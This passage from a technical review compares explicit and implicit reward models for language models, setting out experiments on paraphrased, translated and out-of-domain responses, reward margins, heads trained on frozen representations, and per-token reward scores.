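The explicit model was more accurate than the implicit one under two narrower shifts tested with Gemma-2B. In the first, the models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In the second, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but the responses were new ones from Llama-3-8B models.

Each reward model then labelled new responses for further rounds of DPO. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, started at 10.1%. Two rounds raised it to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model and 11.1% with labels from the implicit one, so a difference of a few points in reward-model accuracy can matter to the final policy.

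### The same answers in other words

None of these tests changed the wording of a response while keeping its meaning, which is the change that should matter most if implicit models rely on particular tokens. Razin and colleagues made that change in a small controlled experiment. (Yong Lin is an author of both papers, so they aren't fully independent.)

They used 80 training prompts and 40 test prompts, each asking a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They paired each prompt with one of four handwritten preferred responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and one of four dispreferred ones that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". The paraphrases were "My response would be certainly" or "absolutely" for agreement, and "I lean toward nope" or "not really" for disagreement. The researchers trained all the parameters of four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters,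 with three random seeds per model.

| Responses | Prompts | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | training and test | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrased | training | 1 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | test | 1 | 0.019 |

Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

The implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases in the wrong order almost every time. Their accuracy was 0.02, far below the 0.5 of the one-token theorem. The update formula for longer responses allows this, as in the earlier example with "yes" and "certainly".

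A simpler cause, the first word of each response, may also have contributed. Two of the four original dispreferred responses begin with "My", and none of the original preferred responses do. Training an implicit model on these pairs makes "My" less likely as a first word, which lowers the reward of both paraphrased preferred responses because they also begin with "My". The paraphrased dispreferred responses begin with "I", which never opened a training response. A bias against "My" would therefore affect every paraphrased pair and push accuracy towards 0.

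Both possible causes are token-level cues. The explicit models were trained on the same responses and could also have learned to penalise "My", but they ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. So the experiment supports the claim that implicit models depend more on particular tokens. But it has only two paraphrases on each side, so it gives a poor estimate of how much paraphrasing usually harms performance.

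The max-margin separator calculated before reward training also ranked nearly all the paraphrased pairs correctly. With only 80 training prompts, a separator would almost certainly exist even for arbitrary labels, but we would not expect it to rank the paraphrases correctly. The representations must therefore already have distinguished agreement from disagreement in a way that carried over to new words.

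### Chat and maths responses

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues used six instruction-tuned models with one to eight billion parameters, again training all parameters and using three seeds. They trained one set of reward models on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which pairs correct solutions to maths problems with incorrect ones. Explicit and implicit models reached similar training losses, and training accuracy was above 0.993, so a worse fit to the training pairs can't explain the differences on new pairs.

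Each test set had 200 pairs. To change the wording of the chat responses, the researchers had GPT-4.1 paraphrase them or translate them into French or Spanish. They checked 40 paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept the original meaning. For domain shift, they tested the chat-trained models on maths and code problems, and the maths-trained models on chat and code. They used the maths problems in RewardBench as the token-level shift for the maths-trained models.

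| Training data | Test | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | in distribution | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | token-level shift | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | domain shift | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | in distribution | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | token-level shift | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | domain shift | 0.505 | 0.517 |

After chat training, the explicit models were more accurate than the implicit ones on reworded responses, but they were no more robust to the rewording. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by between 0.06 and 0.07 for both kinds. Translation lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 0.107 in French and 0.090 in Spanish, compared with 0.030 and 0.034 for the implicit models. The explicit models' lead therefore shrank from 0.106 on the original responses to 0.063 on the reworded ones.

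Razin and colleagues argue that the original test set already involves a token-level shift, because its responses resemble the training responses in structure but use different words. If so, the lead of 0.106 is evidence of token dependence. This is plausible, but further rewording did not widen the gap, as one would still expect it to if they were right.

The maths results fit the theory much better. Both kinds of model reached about 97% on RewardMATH, but on RewardBench maths the implicit models fell almost to chance while the explicit ones scored 98.8%. The explicit models scored higher in all 18 comparisons. However, RewardBench maths is a separate dataset rather than a rewording of RewardMATH, so its solutions may also differ in length, layout or the kinds of mistakes they contain. I doubt that a small model would learn to check mathematics from 1,000 pairs.

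 More probably both kinds picked up some easier cue, and only the cue that the explicit models used also worked on RewardBench.

The published error ranges for these results cover variation between random seeds, but not variation from the choice of test pairs. Each test set has 200 pairs, so the explicit models' lead of 0.029 on French translations amounts to about six pairs.

### Where the implicit models did better

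Most of the implicit models' lead under domain shift comes from one test set.

| Training data | Test set | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | 0.513 | 0.737 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 0.754 | 0.830 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 0.604 | 0.740 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 0.487 | 0.475 |

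After chat training, RewardBench maths accounts for about three quarters of the lead. After maths training, neither explicit nor implicit reward models could rank chat responses better than chance, and including four versions of the chat test set in the average hides the implicit models' clear lead on code.

Razin and colleagues leave the question of why implicit models did better here to future work. The starting language model may already assign higher probability to correct code than to faulty code. Because the implicit reward divides by the starting model's probability, this could explain the lead only by affecting how training changes the probabilities.

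*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) includes RewardBench scores for Gemma-2B, with maths and code combined in a reasoning category. Whether the explicit or implicit model scored higher in that category depended on the training data. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored 83.0% and the implicit one 71.7%, the opposite of what Razin and colleagues found. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit model scored 73.6% and the explicit one 62.0%.

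The UltraFeedback training set in the 2024 experiments had about 100,000 examples, roughly 50 times as many as Razin and colleagues used. Explicit models may therefore need more chat data before they do well on maths and code. The in-distribution results also suggest that the amount of data matters, since explicit models led on UltraFeedback by 10.6 points with 2,000 pairs but by an average of only 1.7 in the larger experiments. But the language models and training settings also differed, so confirming this would require an experiment that varies only the amount of data.

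Neither paper trained a model with more than eight billion parameters. Explicit reward models also score higher on *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark of diverse preferences. Four explicit models with seven or eight billion parameters ranked between 61.9% and 70.0% of pairs correctly, while an implicit model derived from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO ranked 55.4% correctly. But different developers trained these models on different data, so the gap may have little to do with how each model computes its reward.

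### Reward margins

Accuracy does not measure the size of the margin, which matters when developers use the rewards for reinforcement learning. The table gives the average scaled margins that Razin and colleagues measured. A scaled margin is the absolute difference between the two rewards in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of the model's rewards on the test set.

| Training data | Test | Explicit scaled margin | Implicit scaled margin |
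|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | in distribution | 1.014 | 0.813 |
| UltraFeedback | token-level shift | 0.976 | 0.763 |
| UltraFeedback | domain shift | 0.807 | 0.726 |
| RewardMATH | in distribution | 1.602 | 1.377 |
| RewardMATH | token-level shift | 1.667 | 1.035 |
| RewardMATH | domain shift | 0.755 | 0.604 |

The average scaled margin can't exceed 2, which it reaches only if every pair contains the same two different reward values. If the rewards were independent draws from a normal distribution, the average would be about 1.13. A much lower average means that rewards differ less between responses to the same prompt than between responses to different prompts.

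Reinforcement learning makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If all the responses to a prompt get nearly the same reward, they are all close to the average and the policy changes slowly. Razin and colleagues cite their earlier proofs of this effect. The variance of the reward over a policy's responses is half the expected squared margin between two independently sampled responses, so small margins mean low variance.

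The explicit models' larger margins should therefore speed up training, but faster training is desirable only if the rewards are accurate. On RewardBench maths, the chat-trained explicit models had a scaled margin of 1.092 and an accuracy of 0.513. Such rewards would move a policy quickly, but towards incorrect solutions nearly as often as correct ones. The measurements also use test-set responses, whereas reinforcement learning depends on the margins between responses the policy generates.

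### Testing other explanations

Explicit and implicit rewards differ in other ways besides their dependence on tokens. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment had already provided evidence against the idea that implicit models do worse because they must learn to generate good responses. Razin and colleagues tested two more explanations, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the UltraFeedback training pairs.

The representations at earlier tokens normally affect only the implicit reward, and they might be misleading because the response is still incomplete. To test this, the researchers trained an explicit model whose head acts on the average representation over the whole response. They also trained an implicit model without the reference model, using ln π(y | x) as its reward. Both variants behaved much like the originals. Explicit models were still more accurate on reworded responses, and implicit models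 did as well or better under domain shift.

These controls make both explanations less likely for this model and dataset. Razin and colleagues note that intermediate representations could still cause problems when the last token reverses the meaning of a response.

After chat training, generative verifiers that use the probability of "Yes" as the reward had an accuracy of 0.714 in distribution, 0.666 under token-level shift and 0.616 under domain shift. After maths training, the figures were 0.979, 0.918 and 0.563 respectively.

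This pattern resembles that of the explicit models, even though a verifier, like an implicit model, has no separate head and gets its reward from the unembedding matrix. The unembedding matrix alone therefore doesn't seem to cause the sensitivity to wording. The more likely cause is that an implicit reward scores the response's own tokens, whereas a verifier always scores the same token. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the verifiers used a different training loss.

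### Heads on frozen representations

All these experiments trained the network, so they don't show how well a head can do when the representations stay fixed. ArmoRM provides some evidence on this. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) froze an eight-billion-parameter network and fitted a linear layer to predict 19 ratings, such as helpfulness and correctness. They stored the representations and fitted the layer on a CPU with standard linear-regression software. They then trained a small non-linear network to weight the ratings for each prompt.

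ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its frozen network. The reasoning score rose from 86.4 to 97.3, while the easy chat score fell from 99.4 to 96.9. Earlier preference training had already shaped the frozen representations, so the result shows that a new head can extract more from a trained reward model, but it does not show that an ordinary language model's representations are sufficient. The extra rating data and the non-linear weighting may account for much of the gain.

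Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, trained either a small neural network or a set of decision trees on representations from Gemma-2B, without training Gemma-2B itself as a reward model. They compared the results with reward models fine-tuned from language models. The prompts came from datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. Another reward model supplied the preference labels, and the researchers added errors to between 5% and 45% of them.

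On harmlessness, reward heads trained on frozen representations did as well as a fine-tuned Gemma-2B. On helpfulness they did worse, and the fine-tuned models gained more from additional data and cleaner labels. With few or very noisy labels, the heads matched or beat fine-tuning. With 10,000 examples, training the small neural network head took 28 seconds on a CPU, while fine-tuning Gemma-2B took 79 minutes on a GPU. The heads weren't linear, so a linear one might have done worse.

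*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) compares the standard loss with ordinary binary classification across more than 12,000 experimental setups with six language models. The rationale is that a reward model only has to put the responses in the right order.

What a head can use may also depend on where in the network the reward forms. Nadaf tracked how the reward difference between two responses grows through the layers. In Skywork-Reward, it reached half its final value only about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it did so earlier on average, but the depth varied much more from pair to pair. The final head would therefore recover little of Skywork-Reward's ranking if applied to the middle layers, though a head trained on those layers might recover more.

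None of these papers reports whether a single linear head on frozen representations can correctly rank every pair in a full-size preference dataset. With 60,000 pairs, even modest label noise would probably rule out a perfect fit. If 10% of the labels were random, then by Cover's count, almost certainly no linear head with D = 2,048 could rank all 6,000 of those pairs correctly. A more informative measurement would be the share of pairs that the best head ranks correctly, on both the training data and new data.

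### Scores for every one-token response

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten public explicit reward models, including ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward, in the one-token setting of Theorem 2. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 models and 256,000 for Gemma models.

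Many of these tokens are word fragments or pieces of code that probably never appeared as a complete response in training. Under the theorem's assumptions, an implicit model would give all such tokens the same score. The explicit models gave them a wide range of scores, and the highest-scoring answers were mostly sensible. One two-billion-parameter model ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and a three-billion-parameter model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first.

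The models differed more in what they scored lowest. The smaller model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words about violence, and the larger one mostly to fragments of code. The larger model also scored "homosexuals" near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups are overrepresented in dispreferred training responses, so the models learn to give the words themselves low scores. If so, explicit models also learn token-level cues.

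The researchers repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". If the hidden representation were just the sum of a prompt vector and a response vector, a linear head would rank the tokens identically for both questions. The rankings differed, with negative words scoring higher on the "worst" question. But the rankings weren't simple opposites, because many tokens scored badly on both questions and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both.

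More common words also tended to get higher rewards. After Christian and colleagues allowed for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained statistically significant in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspect the effect comes from the underlying language models, which learn during pre-training how often each word occurs. They didn't run the same test on implicit reward models, so it's unknown whether those are more biased towards common words.
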